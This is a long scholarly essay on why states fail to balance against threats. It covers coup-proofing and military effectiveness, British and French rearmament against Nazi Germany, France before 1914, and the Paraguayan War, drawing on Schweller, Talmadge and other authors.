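In *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined how much such measures matter in battle. Talmadge notes that nearly all politicians interfere with their armies, and that some intrusive leaders have had very good ones. The important differences are in how leaders handle promotions, training, command and information. Leaders using what Talmadge calls best practices promote competent officers, insist on realistic training, let field commanders make decisions, and encourage them to share information. Leaders using worst practices do roughly the opposite.

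Talmadge compared North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. None of the four was a democracy, and the states in each pair were fairly similar in the conditions that usually explain military performance. Talmadge judged performance by whether units held together, carried out basic tactics and managed complex operations. Casualty figures alone are not enough, since an army can have low losses because it is skilled or because it fled. Victory is also an unreliable measure, since a good army can lose to a much stronger enemy.

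South Vietnam had about the same population and level of development as the North, and it received a great deal of American aid. Its leaders generally used worst practices, and its army generally fought badly. The leaders treated the 1st Division much better, however, and Talmadge found that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units in the major battles. This comparison is the most persuasive in the study because the division had the same government, culture and foreign patron as the rest of the South Vietnamese army.

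Iran had three times Iraq's population and a richer economy, while Iraq had better weapons and stronger allies. Both governments weakened their own armies, and for most of the first six years of the war neither could turn its advantages into victory. Early on, Iranian regular units that had trained under the Shah showed more tactical skill than the revolutionary volunteers, but Iran's leaders credited the volunteers.

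Iraq's army then improved. In a 2013 article, *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge used newly declassified documents to argue that Saddam Hussein changed all four practices because he had come to see the threats differently. After the war Saddam changed them back, and the army performed poorly in 1991 and 2003. Regime type can't explain the improvement or the decline, since Saddam was a dictator throughout. But the article presents its findings as theory development, so Iraq should count for less as a test of the theory.

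Talmadge's later book on the same four armies, *The Dictator's Army*, concludes that authoritarian regimes facing serious coup threats tend to waste their military power. Those with little fear of a coup and ambitious aims abroad tend to adopt the practices usually associated with democracies. In a statistical study, *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge combined coup incidence with subtler signs of trouble between governments and their armed forces. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* summarises their conclusion: such trouble is a key determinant of success in war. That makes it less likely that the four armies were simply unusual, though a correlation across many wars can't show what any particular ruler feared.

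### Whose failure is it?

A ruler can rationally weaken the army. Suppose a dictator thinks that a professional army would defeat any invader but has a 40 per cent chance of staging a successful coup in the next ten years. Coup-proofing would cut that chance to 10 per cent, but the army would then lose to any invader. Suppose also that the chance of an invasion is 10 per cent and independent of the chance of a coup. The dictator then has a 40 per cent chance of losing power with the professional army, but only a 19 per cent chance of losing it to a coup or an invasion with the coup-proofed army. Coup-proofing also raises the country's risk of conquest from zero to 10 per cent.

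In this example, the dictator should prefer the professional army only once the chance of invasion exceeds one in three. Conquest would remove the dictator too, so the dictator's interests conflict with the country's only below that point. In practice, the dictator should switch at a somewhat lower risk, since a weak army may tempt an invader. Saddam's reforms fit this pattern, since by 1986 Iran had captured Iraqi territory on the Persian Gulf and defeat had become easier to imagine.

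David recognised that rulers may "protect themselves at the expense of promoting the long-term security of the state". This is a failure for the state, and it is underbalancing if Schweller's conditions are met. It may still be a success for the ruler, who may understand the foreign danger perfectly well but worry more about the generals.

Omnibalancing differs most from Schweller's regime vulnerability in how rulers respond to the foreign threat. Schweller's vulnerable government looks for allies against that threat, while David's ruler may ally with it. A coup-proofing dictator may easily raise money and soldiers, then deliberately use them poorly. A state can have both problems, but a new tax would help only with the one Schweller describes.

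### Observing fear, and where the theory stops

Omnibalancing explains a ruler's choices by the ruler's fears, so evidence of those fears must be independent of the choices. Miller thought it unrealistic to interview leaders about how secure they were, and instead inferred their fears from public statements and from how they responded to threats. Inferring fear from responses is circular if the responses include the alignment that the fear is supposed to explain. Public statements can also mislead, because a frightened ruler has good reason to sound confident and a secure one may exaggerate a threat to justify a crackdown.

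Counting coups is more objective but misses rulers whose precautions work. Narang and Talmadge reduced this problem by adding subtler signs. But some of these signs, such as political commissars in army units, are themselves precautions, so they can help to explain defeat but can't independently show that fear caused the precautions. Private records are better evidence, which is why the Iraqi documents are valuable. Geography can also help. South Vietnam's 1st Division had its headquarters at Hue, close to the North and about 400 miles from Saigon. It was in a good position to meet an invasion but too far away to seize the capital easily, which may be why the government let it become good at fighting. An observer could have judged the division's position from a map without knowing how the government treated it.

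Secure democracies mostly fall outside the theory. A prime minister who loses an election can usually leave office safely, and doesn't have to wonder whether the army will accept the result. Miller left out the Baltic states, judging their politics too open for the theory's conditions to hold. The exclusion is fair, but it removes half of the original puzzle, since Miller began by asking why the weakest republics were the most anti-Russian.

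Miller also broadened the definition of an internal threat to include opposition parties, protests and hostile media. This was reasonable for Ukraine, where a president who lost power might face prosecution. But if the broader definition were applied everywhere, every politician who worries about votes would count as an omnibalancer, and the theory would differ little from Schweller's account of vulnerable governments. It seems better to use the broader definition only where rulers who lose power can also lose their freedom or their lives.

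David left out every European state, but some European rulers also had reason to fear domestic rivals. Greek officers seized power in 1967, and French generals in Algiers rebelled against Charles de Gaulle in 1961. Boris Yeltsin's Russia is harder to classify because he sent tanks against parliament in 1993 but still had to win an election in 1996.

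## Britain and France facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s

British and French leaders in the 1930s could lose office without fearing for their lives, so omnibalancing explains little about their behaviour. Schweller's theory should explain more, since both governments had to agree on the German threat, find the money for arms and persuade voters. Both countries also had the means to resist. In 1939 the combined gross domestic product of the British and French empires was 60 per cent larger than that of Germany and Italy, according to *Interwar*, a chapter in Jonathan Fennell's history of the British and Commonwealth armies. Yet Adolf Hitler, who became German chancellor in January 1933, introduced conscription in 1935, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, and took Austria and then part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, all without a war. Britain and France fought only after he attacked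 Poland in September 1939.

### Ten years of peace, renewed annually

On 15 August 1919 the British war cabinet told the armed services to assume that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. This Ten Year Rule was mainly meant to limit spending. The First World War had raised government debt from about 25 per cent of national income to about 135 per cent, as Duncan Weldon explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. For most of the 1920s interest on the debt cost more than £300 million a year, well over twice what the army, navy and air force got between them.

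Winston Churchill, who later led the calls for rearmament, was chancellor of the exchequer from 1924 to 1929 and wanted to cut defence spending to make room for a cut in income tax. He warned the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that the socialists could win the next election if the government didn't make the defence cuts. In 1928 he persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's central military planning body, to make the rule rolling, so that the assumed ten years of peace restarted every day.

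Germany was hardly a threat at the time, so none of this was underbalancing against it. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and the French War Ministry estimated that in 1928 Germany spent only 28 per cent as much on defence as Britain did. Britain's defence spending also fell less than people often suppose, from 2.9 per cent of GDP in 1927/8 to 2.7 per cent in 1930/1.

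The Cabinet dropped the rule in early 1932 because of Japan's aggression in Asia, not because of anything in Europe. It said the services should not treat the decision as permission to spend more, since the country was in a slump.

British officials recognised the German danger quite early. In 1934 the Defence Requirements Committee, a group of service chiefs and senior officials, named Germany as Britain's "ultimate" potential enemy. It recommended a force of five mechanised divisions to fight on the Continent, supported by 14 infantry divisions from the part-time Territorial Army. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, accepted that Britain needed such a force to keep Germany out of the Low Countries. But he doubted that Germany would be ready for war within five years, and wanted to spread the army's programme over a longer period. The Council on Geostrategy, a British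 think tank, says the committee itself blocked a field army for Europe. The account in *Interwar* is more convincing, because the committee asked for a stronger army again in its later reports.

### What each country spent

The chapter also gives yearly defence spending in each national currency, in millions:

| Year | Britain (pounds) | France (francs) | Germany (reichsmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
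| 1933 | 107.6 | 13,431 | 750 |
| 1934 | 113.9 | 11,601 | 4,093 |
| 1935 | 137.0 | 12,800 | 5,492 |
| 1936 | 185.9 | 15,101 | 10,271 |
| 1937 | 256.3 | 21,580 | 10,963 |
| 1938 | 397.4 | 29,153 | 17,247 |
| 1939 | 719.0 | 93,687 | 38,000 |

Exchange rates were too unstable to compare amounts reliably, but the table shows how fast each country raised its defence spending. From 1933 to 1938, German spending rose 23-fold, British spending 3.7-fold and French spending 2.2-fold. Much of the German increase reflects a very low starting point. From 1934 to 1938, German spending rose 4.2-fold and British spending 3.5-fold. France cut its defence spending by 14 per cent in 1934, the year in which Germany's rose more than fivefold, and did not exceed its 1933 level until 1936.

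Germany also devoted more of its economy to arms. According to the History Learning Site (2012), a teaching site, military spending in 1938 was 17 per cent of GDP in Germany and 8 per cent in Britain. Weldon's figure for Britain is similar. Estimates of British spending in 1937 range from 3.8 per cent of national product in Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) to 7 per cent on the teaching site, so the trend is more reliable than any single year's figure.

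Britain put most of its early rearmament effort into the Royal Air Force (RAF). Between 1933/4 and 1938/9 the RAF's budget rose eightfold, from £16.8 million to £133.8 million, and went from the smallest of the three services' budgets to the largest. The army's budget rose about threefold and the navy's rather less. Ministers dreaded the bombing of British cities and hoped that a strong air force would deter Germany. Industry also lacked the skilled workers and machine tools to carry out every programme at once. The regular army stayed at around 200,000 men while Germany's grew fivefold between 1932 and 1938.

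### Munich and the turn of 1939

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, but Britain did not. Chamberlain, Britain's prime minister since 1937, flew to Germany three times, and Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Germany have the territory.

Britain was poorly prepared to fight that month. Of the 26 RAF fighter squadrons available for home defence, only six had the most modern aircraft. London had about a third of the anti-aircraft guns and searchlights it needed, and the army hoped to send two divisions to France. By September 1939 the RAF had 39 fighter squadrons, 26 of them with modern aircraft, and a working chain of radar stations. By early October more than 150,000 British soldiers had crossed the Channel.

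The British government expanded its plans for the army in early 1939. On 22 February the Cabinet approved an expeditionary force of four infantry and two armoured divisions, with four Territorial divisions in reserve. The regular force was roughly what the Defence Requirements Committee had wanted five years earlier. On 15 March German troops occupied Prague. Two weeks later the Cabinet doubled the Territorial Army from 13 divisions to 26, and on 31 March Chamberlain promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence. In April the Cabinet approved the industrial capacity for a 32-division army, and the government announced the first peacetime conscription in British history.

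Three weeks before Germany occupied Prague, the Cabinet had already decided to send a proper army to the Continent, so the occupation can't be the whole explanation. Ministers had begun to worry that France would not hold out, or would not even try, if Britain left it to do all the fighting on land.

By then the army could get almost any sum it asked for, but it could not train or equip men fast enough to spend it. In December 1938 the cabinet secretary had said that the scale of the preparations was about right, but added, "I wish we had started rearming a year earlier".

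### France's governments and its three camps

Schweller presents France as the more damaged country. In a review for E-International Relations, Herrington writes that the prime minister changed 35 times during the Third Republic (1870–1940) and that there were 24 other changes of ministry. The list of French premiers shows that the first number can apply only to the years between the wars. France had 35 premierships, and so 34 changes, from the armistice of 1918 to the defeat of 1940. The second number depends heavily on what counts as a change. The years after Hitler took power matter most for the German threat, and between February 1933 and September 1939 France had 14 cabinets, which lasted less than six months on average.

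These figures exaggerate the turmoil somewhat, because the same politicians kept returning to office. Only eight men led the 14 cabinets, and one of them, Édouard Daladier, ran the defence ministry without a break from June 1936 until after the war began.

French society was divided. In February 1934 right-wing leagues rioted outside parliament, and the police killed more than a dozen people. Two years later the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and Radicals, won the election, and many conservatives came to fear a revolution at home at least as much as they feared Germany.

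French leaders fell into three camps over Hitler. Optimists thought he was grandstanding. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but would let him have Eastern Europe if that kept the peace in the West. The split between realists and pessimists probably did more harm than their disagreement with the optimists, because evidence of Hitler's ambitions could win over an optimist, while pessimists already accepted that evidence and still opposed helping Poland or Czechoslovakia.

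Schweller judged that this left France "politically incapable of choosing sides" and of building a consistent set of alliances. France had treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia and signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1935, but the French and Soviets never added a military agreement to their pact. Many on the French right would not cooperate with communists, and many generals had a low opinion of the Red Army. French leaders also made help for their eastern allies depend on Britain, and refused to balance against Germany alongside Poland when the British would not join.

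Domestic division wasn't the only problem with these alliances. Poland and Czechoslovakia disputed territory with each other. The French army had prepared to defend France from behind the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the German border, and was badly suited to attacking Germany to help an ally. Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, counts this military inflexibility among the main constraints on French policy. When German troops entered the Rhineland, French generals had no small force ready to push them out and told ministers that doing so would require a large mobilisation, a few weeks before an election.

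The French also agreed that they did not want another war, having lost about 1.3 million soldiers in the last one. Robert Young, a historian of French policy quoted in H-France's *Forum on Robert J. Young*, thinks that anyone who grasps the French people's "genuine abhorrence of war" will stop condemning their irresolution. This abhorrence would have made a government hesitate even if the public had been united on everything else.

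### How the two cases fit the four causes

From the reviews by Herrington and Stangler, one can put together how Schweller sees the two countries on each of the four domestic causes:

| Cause | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Eventual agreement on the threat, none on strategy | None: three camps |
| Elite cohesion | Split between engaged appeasement and Churchill's alliance | Severe fragmentation |
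| Social cohesion | Voters wanted social spending, not arms | Deep class and ideological divisions |
| Regime vulnerability | Leaders feared for domestic stability | High: weak institutions and short-lived governments |

In September 1936 the Popular Front launched a 14-billion-franc arms programme, the largest France had ever attempted in peacetime. It did so when the country was most divided, and when the conditions in the French column suggest that France should hardly have been able to respond at all. Hansard (1937) records British government estimates of defence spending for 1937 of £257 million for Britain and the equivalent of £172 million for France. The French figure is respectable, given that Britain had the larger economy and a much bigger navy to pay for.

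Britain's failure to counter Germany looks more like agreement on an inadequate policy than like a deadlock. The ministers in charge agreed with each other fairly well until 1938. Churchill's supporters disagreed with Chamberlain's about strategy, but Churchill held no office until the war began and had few followers in parliament, so his faction could embarrass the government but not block it.

The British government is also hard to call vulnerable, because it had a majority of more than 200 seats after the 1935 election. Stangler reports Schweller's point that Chamberlain had an electoral interest in a peaceful settlement, but most prime ministers have that interest.

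Labour, the main opposition party, was divided over rearmament. According to Chatham House, at the party's 1936 conference Hugh Dalton wanted to press ahead with it, while the party leader, Clement Attlee, warned that militarism could bring fascism to Britain.

There is better evidence that leaders feared what voters might do. In November 1936 Baldwin told the House of Commons that if he had called an election on rearmament a few years earlier, he would certainly have lost it. But he had never tried, and public opinion was less pacifist than he implied. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll of more than 11 million people in 1934 and 1935, 6.8 million said other nations should use force if necessary to stop an aggressor, and 2.4 million disagreed. The volunteers who ran the poll supported the League of Nations and did not draw a random sample, so the result proves little about the whole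 electorate, but it does suggest that British governments could have asked voters for more than they did.

### Was Britain buying time?

On the traditional view, Chamberlain made concessions because he thought they would satisfy Hitler. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, note that governments also make concessions to concentrate on a more dangerous enemy or to delay a war until they are better prepared, and argue that Britain was mainly trying to delay. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and expected rearmament to reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) replied in the same journal, in *Correspondence*, and historians still disagree about what Chamberlain intended.

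Military advice in the archives supports Ripsman and Levy. In March 1938 the chiefs of staff told ministers that no pressure from Britain and its allies could save Czechoslovakia from defeat. On 20 September, ten days before Munich, Hastings Ismay of the Committee of Imperial Defence wrote that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months, when Britain's air defences would be stronger. The number of modern fighter squadrons a year later suggests that Ismay was right about air defences.

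The evidence about Chamberlain himself points more towards wishful thinking. A leader who regards a settlement as a pause before war should speed up rearmament once he has it. Instead, Chamberlain told the Cabinet on 31 October 1938 that people were putting too much emphasis on rearmament, as if the Munich agreement had made more of it necessary, and that he still hoped for better relations with the dictators. Stangler notes that Schweller is ambivalent about him. Schweller denies that Chamberlain's judgement came from naivety, but accuses him of hubris for thinking that he knew Hitler's intentions.

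Most likely, the generals wanted to delay war until their forces were stronger, while the prime minister hoped to avoid it altogether. Rearmament made sense as insurance in either case, so the spending figures can't show which aim drove policy.

Germany also benefited from the extra time. It more than doubled its military spending in 1939, took over Czech weapons and arms factories, and no longer faced a Czech army of more than 30 divisions. But Britain and France together built 1,412 tanks in the first half of 1940, while Germany built 558. Anyone who expected in 1938 that the Allies would outproduce Germany was therefore right, but Germany attacked in May 1940, before the Allies had gained much from their lead.

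### Leaving the land war to France

Christensen and Snyder (1990) explain the weak response without much reference to domestic politics. They argue that when there are several great powers, a threatened state may rush to an ally's side or pass the buck by leaving the ally to fight, depending on whether its leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, leaders thought attackers had the advantage and feared that an ally would collapse within weeks, so they went to war together. After four years of trench warfare, leaders thought defenders had the advantage. They expected any attack on an ally to be slow and to bring the attacker heavy losses, so passing the buck looked safe.

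British planning fits buck-passing very well. The strategy was for France to hold the line on the Continent while Britain blockaded and bombed Germany and took its time building up an army. Spending followed the same pattern. The RAF's budget rose eightfold because nobody else was going to defend London from bombers, while the army's rose much less because France could stand in for a British army. A general reluctance to pay for defence would explain low spending overall but not this difference between the services.

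The decision of February 1939 is further evidence, because ministers' confidence that France would do its part had changed since Munich, while the British party system and class structure had not.

However, passing the buck to an ally that is too weak is still underbalancing. After Germany took Austria, it had nearly twice as many people as France, and British ministers knew this. The buck-passing account explains why they thought an army unnecessary, but it does not show that their judgement was sound.

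### Who would pay

In *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither* (2003), the political scientist Kevin Narizny proposed a domestic explanation that competes with Schweller's. He argued that classes disagree about rearmament because its burdens fall on them unequally. A large programme usually means higher taxes on the wealthy and more state control of industry. Conservative governments resist both, so they are slower to rearm than left-wing governments, despite their reputation for being strong on defence.

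French military spending partly fits the argument. It was low in 1934 and 1935, when centre and right-wing governments were cutting budgets to protect the franc, and began to rise quickly under the Popular Front. It tripled in 1939 under Daladier, whose finance minister had ended the 40-hour week and regained investors' confidence. French business was evidently more willing to support rearmament once workers were bearing more of the cost. This is still a class explanation, but it implies that a left-wing government may struggle to rearm if the rich can move their money abroad.

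In Britain, Churchill suggested in July 1936 that up to 30 per cent of industrial production might go to arms under a state of emergency. According to CEPA, an American think tank, Chamberlain thought this could lead to a coercive state that would crowd out industry and wreck trade. The following spring Chamberlain nevertheless proposed a new tax on the growth of business profits to help pay for defence. The City of London was furious, and the government replaced it with a simpler and milder tax. The episode supports Narizny's view of the interests involved, but it also shows a conservative chancellor going further than business wanted. The Labour Party is harder for Narizny to explain, because it stood to gain from taxing the rich for arms but voted against the arms budget until 1937.

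### Solvency as the fourth arm of defence

Treasury officials had their own strategic argument against rearming too quickly. They expected another long war like the First World War, in which the side with greater reserves of money, industry and food would win. They called economic strength the "fourth arm of defence", alongside the navy, army and air force. Britain might lose a short war if it rearmed too slowly, but rearming too quickly would use up the resources it needed to win a long one.

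Until 1938 this argument largely determined policy. The government gave each service a fixed ration of money, and Treasury officials examined the strategic value of major purchases. In the British Cabinet's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938), for example, the minister for the co-ordination of defence explains that he had to ask the services for revised cost forecasts before he could complete his recommendations. His first report, in December 1937, had ranked the defence of allies' territory last of the military's four tasks. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the government gave rearmament full priority and began to base the budget on strategy.

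The Treasury was right that Britain's finances were fragile and that its factories lacked skilled workers. By early 1941 the country had almost run out of gold and dollars and depended on American aid. But these problems do less to justify the pace of rearmament before 1938, since well over a million people were unemployed and the government could have started training engineers in 1934. Lack of money and skills limited how fast Britain could rearm, but when to start and what to buy first were political choices.

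### Would buying time still be underbalancing?

If Ripsman and Levy are right, Schweller has the wrong explanation for the later part of the British case. Leaders who recognise a threat, agree on a plan and carry it out do not lack consensus, and concessions that gain time for rearmament can be part of balancing. From the spring of 1938 Britain was building up its own forces about as fast as it could. It did much worse with alliances. Its talks with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939 were slow and half-hearted, and Stalin signed a pact with Hitler that August.

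Under the buying-time account, Britain needed time because it had already fallen behind by 1936, so the account does not excuse the previous four years. The defeat of 1940 does not show whether Britain did enough, because *Interwar* reports a consensus that the Allies had enough equipment to avoid it. A fairer standard is what the government's advisers asked for. In 1934 they identified the enemy and the army needed to face it, but the Cabinet did not approve such an army until 1939. By that standard, Britain underbalanced on land, whatever Chamberlain hoped to gain at Munich.

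If Britain had moved its whole rearmament programme forward by a year, spending in 1935 what it actually spent in 1936 and so on up to 1938, it would have needed an extra £582 million over those four years, 60 per cent more than it spent. The Treasury could reasonably have called that impossible, but the Cabinet also halved the 1934 committee's request for about £40 million over five years to fix the army's worst shortages.

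## France before 1914 and the Paraguayan War as tests of the theory

Britain and France both responded weakly to Hitler, and both had quarrelling politicians or reluctant voters. But nearly every country has those, and if states that balanced well were just as divided, division wouldn't explain the weak responses. Schweller therefore needs cases that turned out differently, and the book has two. In his account, France first failed to balance against Germany between 1877 and 1913 and then succeeded. In the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, also known as the War of the Triple Alliance, a small and cohesive state attacked much larger neighbours that were divided.

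### France before and after 1898

Comparing France at different times holds many factors constant. Throughout these years it was a parliamentary republic with the same strong neighbour, Germany, which had defeated it in 1870–71 and taken Alsace and part of Lorraine.

Herrington's review for E-International Relations compares France before and after 1898. Until then, the French elite was split between republicans and royalists, clericals and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Republicans and anticlericals held back military spending for fear of strengthening their domestic enemies. Governments avoided policies that looked costly abroad or risky at home, while the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, built a network of alliances around France. After 1898, the royalists and the Church lost their political influence, and colonial expansion slowed. The economy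 was also growing fast, so the government could raise more money without endangering order at home. France then balanced more effectively, as the theory predicts.

The dates are a problem for this account, because France did a great deal to strengthen itself before 1898, during its supposed paralysis. David Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, describes how France conscripted more men, modernised its artillery and fortified its new eastern border in the 1870s. *France* (2010), a chapter in Hamilton and Herwig's volume on war planning, quotes a parliamentary committee of 1874 that wanted the army to "prepare and organize in advance". By 1890 French railways may have had as much capacity to carry troops to the frontier as German ones. In 1886 the French army became the first to adopt a repeating rifle with smokeless powder. A law of 1889 made 70 per cent of each year's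 conscripts serve three years, whereas previously only half had served the full five. France then had 489,000 men under arms in peacetime and Germany 468,000, although Germany had more people. Between 1891 and 1894 France also negotiated an alliance with Russia, which ended its isolation.

The year 1898 is also an odd date for the return of unity. That January the novelist Émile Zola accused the army of protecting its verdict against Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer it had wrongly convicted of spying for Germany. The dispute set republicans against the officer corps for years, and the formal separation of Church and state came only in 1905. That same year, parliament cut military service from three years to two, and the premier sacked the foreign minister rather than resist German demands. France did not restore three-year service until 1913.

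Schweller's theory can accommodate the Russian alliance, since it expects governments that fear their own public to look for allies. The law of 1889 is harder for the theory to explain because it demanded more of French families. Stevenson judges that domestic resistance held back France and Germany about equally in the 1880s and 1890s, so France's quarrels don't seem to have put it at a special disadvantage.

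### What else changed

Germany's own conduct explains much of the French record. Bismarck had a treaty with Russia, and while it lasted, even a fully united France would probably have struggled to win Russia over. Bismarck's successors let the treaty lapse in 1890, and Russia turned to France.

The German threat on land also rose and fell. It looked serious in the late 1880s, when both countries passed army laws. From 1897 Germany put its money into a navy to challenge Britain, and its army barely grew. France and Germany clashed over Morocco for the second time in 1911. Germany then gave the army priority again and passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913. France returned to three-year service in reply to the second of these. French preparations followed German ones quite closely, regardless of political quarrels in Paris. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta 2007) found something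 similar across sixteen countries between 1870 and 1913: they adjusted their military spending rationally to perceived enemies and potential allies.

For much of the period, France also had a second rival in Britain. From 1884 to 1904, France and Russia competed with Britain in shipbuilding, which used up money that could have gone to the army. The Anglo-French agreement of 1904 settled the main colonial disputes. It is probably Schweller's best evidence, since it came after the break and may be partly due to fading colonial ambitions.

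It is unclear whether France underbalanced before 1898, because Germany may not have been an unappeasable aggressor. Bismarck rejected his generals' proposal for a preventive war against France in 1875. If Germany was content with what it had taken, some of France's caution was nonbalancing.

External pressure doesn't fully explain French policy, though. In 1905 Japan was defeating Russia, France's only major ally, so by balance-of-power logic France should have strengthened its army. Parliament instead shortened military service, largely because so many republicans distrusted the officers. This is the sort of failure Schweller's theory describes, but it happened when, according to the theory, France should have been recovering.

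### A plan to attack

Evan Resnick, a political scientist who reviewed the book, raised a different objection. Schweller's one case of effective balancing, France before 1914, involved an offensive war plan that may have helped bring on the war. Under Plan XVII, which the army adopted in 1913, France would attack Germany as soon as war broke out, rather than absorb a German attack and then strike back as previously planned. If successful balancing makes war more likely, it is a questionable model for other threatened states.

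Stevenson's evidence supports part of this. The three-year law was partly meant to prepare the army for the new offensive. To carry it out, France called up two cohorts of conscripts in the autumn of 1913, so two-thirds of the men under arms were new. German generals saw that the French army was temporarily worse but would be better by 1916, and that new railways would let Russia attack faster by 1917 or 1918, which gave them a reason to fight soon. Meanwhile, France and Russia had become confident enough to risk a war they would have avoided five years earlier. Stevenson considers the arms race necessary for the war but by no means sufficient, since German leaders were still considering peaceful alternatives in the spring of 1914.

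But most of this would have been true even if the French plan had been defensive. Germany had long intended to invade France through Belgium, and its generals were reacting more to French and Russian strength than to whether France planned to attack or defend. Resnick's objection is strongest as a point about kinds of balancing. In the arms race of 1887 to 1893, French fortresses helped persuade German planners that a quick invasion would fail, and the race ended with both sides deterred. France built those defences while it was politically divided, and they may have done more for peace than the offensive army of 1913, though Bismarck's restraint also helped.

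Plan XVII may have been a product of domestic division. Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) treats the army's attachment to attack as an "institutional defense". Republicans wanted short service and large reserves, which suited a defensive war. An army that meant to attack at once could insist that it needed long-serving regulars, and so protect itself from civilians who had been hostile since the Dreyfus Affair. If Snyder is right, Schweller could blame the plan on what remained of France's old quarrels, but that would mean France in 1913 was less united than the comparison requires.

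### Paraguay and its neighbours

The Paraguayan War began with a dispute over Uruguay, the buffer state between Brazil and Argentina. Both countries supported a rebellion that broke out there in 1863. Francisco Solano López, Paraguay's dictator, warned Brazil in August 1864 not to intervene. Brazil invaded Uruguay in October, and López declared war in December. When Argentina refused to let the Paraguayan army cross disputed territory to reach southern Brazil, López declared war on Argentina as well. By then the rebels had won in Uruguay, and on 1 May 1865 its new government formed an alliance with Brazil and Argentina against Paraguay.

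Diego Abente's *The War of the Triple Alliance* compares the four countries around 1860 using an index of trade, government revenue, armed forces, territory and population. The table's last column leaves out the armed forces and rescales the other four measures.

| Country | Population | Armed forces | Share of regional power | Share without armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.1 million | 119,000 | 58% | 59% |
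| Argentina | 1.7 million | 30,000 | 18% | 21% |
| Paraguay | 0.4 million | 57,000 | 14% | 5% |
| Uruguay | 0.25 million | 5,000 | 10% | 15% |

Paraguay had about one person in seven in uniform. The army may have been smaller, since estimates run from 38,000 to 77,000, but raising it was still a remarkable feat of extraction. Brazil's total overstates its strength because it includes 100,000 part-time national guardsmen. Leslie Bethell (2018), in *The Paraguayan War (1864–70)*, puts the regular Brazilian army at fewer than 20,000, with only 2,000 in the southern province that Paraguay meant to invade.

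In Schweller's reading, Paraguay was the kind of united state that realist theory assumes, while Brazil and Argentina were too fragmented and insecure to balance against it. According to Stangler's review for E-International Relations, Schweller thinks Paraguay lost anyway because López still saw Argentina as the divided country of the 1850s, when Buenos Aires and the other provinces had separate governments. López hoped that two of those provinces, Entre Ríos and Corrientes, would keep Argentina out of the war or even take Paraguay's side, but they did neither.

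The attack created the coalition that Paraguay most needed to avoid. Brazil expanded its army to between 60,000 and 70,000 men within a year, and its navy destroyed Paraguay's in June 1865. But the allies were never fully united. Bethell notes that the war was unpopular, especially in Argentina, which had to suppress revolts at home and by the end had only about 4,000 soldiers in Paraguay. Brazil did most of the fighting, and its troops killed López in March 1870. Paraguay lost 40 per cent of its territory and probably 15 to 20 per cent of its people.

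### The better test is Argentina and Brazil

Herrington thinks Schweller should have examined Argentina and Brazil rather than Paraguay. Paraguay was mostly seeking a larger role in the region, not balancing, so its conduct can't show much about why states fail to balance.

Their weak preparations count as underbalancing only if López was a dangerous aggressor who could not be appeased, and historians still dispute whether he was. López said that Brazil's intervention threatened a regional balance of power on which Paraguay's safety depended. Abente points out that no such balance existed, since Brazil was stronger than the other three countries combined. But Abente concludes that nobody can establish whether López was sincerely mistaken or wanted a pretext for expansion. If he was sincere, Brazil might have avoided the war by staying out of Uruguay.

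The domestic part of the explanation has problems too. Brazil's government underestimated the Paraguayan army and saw no reason why Paraguay should be hostile, but there is little sign that factional deadlock caused this failure to recognise a threat. Brazil's internal weakness made its policy more aggressive. The southern province of Rio Grande do Sul had fought for independence until the 1840s, and its ranchers wanted protection for Brazilians in Uruguay. The government in Rio de Janeiro could hardly ignore them, so it sent troops.

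Argentina had been a single state only since the civil war of 1861. President Bartolomé Mitre feared that a powerful Paraguay would encourage the provinces to break away again, so Argentina's internal division gave him a reason to want Paraguay weak. The government spent 37 per cent of its revenue on the military in 1864, so it seems to have been able to pay for an army. It may have been watching its own provinces more closely than the Paraguayan border, in which case omnibalancing explains its behaviour better than Schweller's theory does.

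Both countries were still fragmented when they joined forces, within weeks of the invasion of Argentina. An invasion is about the clearest warning a government can get, so perhaps this only shows that divided states balance late. But that is a more modest finding than the contrast Schweller wanted. Stangler seems right to call this the book's weakest chapter and to find the causal scheme a poor fit.

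### Unity and overexpansion

Resnick also objects that the most coherent states in the book, Paraguay and the fascist powers, overexpanded and came to ruin. Britain and the United States, with their parties, lobbies and elections, were less coherent but balanced well over the long term. Schweller's last chapter adds to the difficulty by presenting the fascist state as the "exemplary mobilizing state", the kind best able to turn a nation's resources into power. Schweller is not recommending fascism, but a theory of how states can meet threats ought to explain why these states handled theirs so badly.

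Schweller partly answers this by predicting that highly coherent states tend to expand when they face no threat. On this view, the wars of Germany and Italy are evidence for the theory.

Paraguay fits the prediction less well. Both of its large neighbours claimed some of its territory and had been slow to recognise its independence, so it faced threats. It was also too weak for expansion to be a reasonable gamble. By Abente's measure it had a seventh of the region's power, and most of that came from an army it could not easily replace. Germany in 1939 was much stronger, but it too took on enemies with a larger combined economy. The prediction explains how these states could go to war on such a scale, but not why they misjudged their chances of winning.

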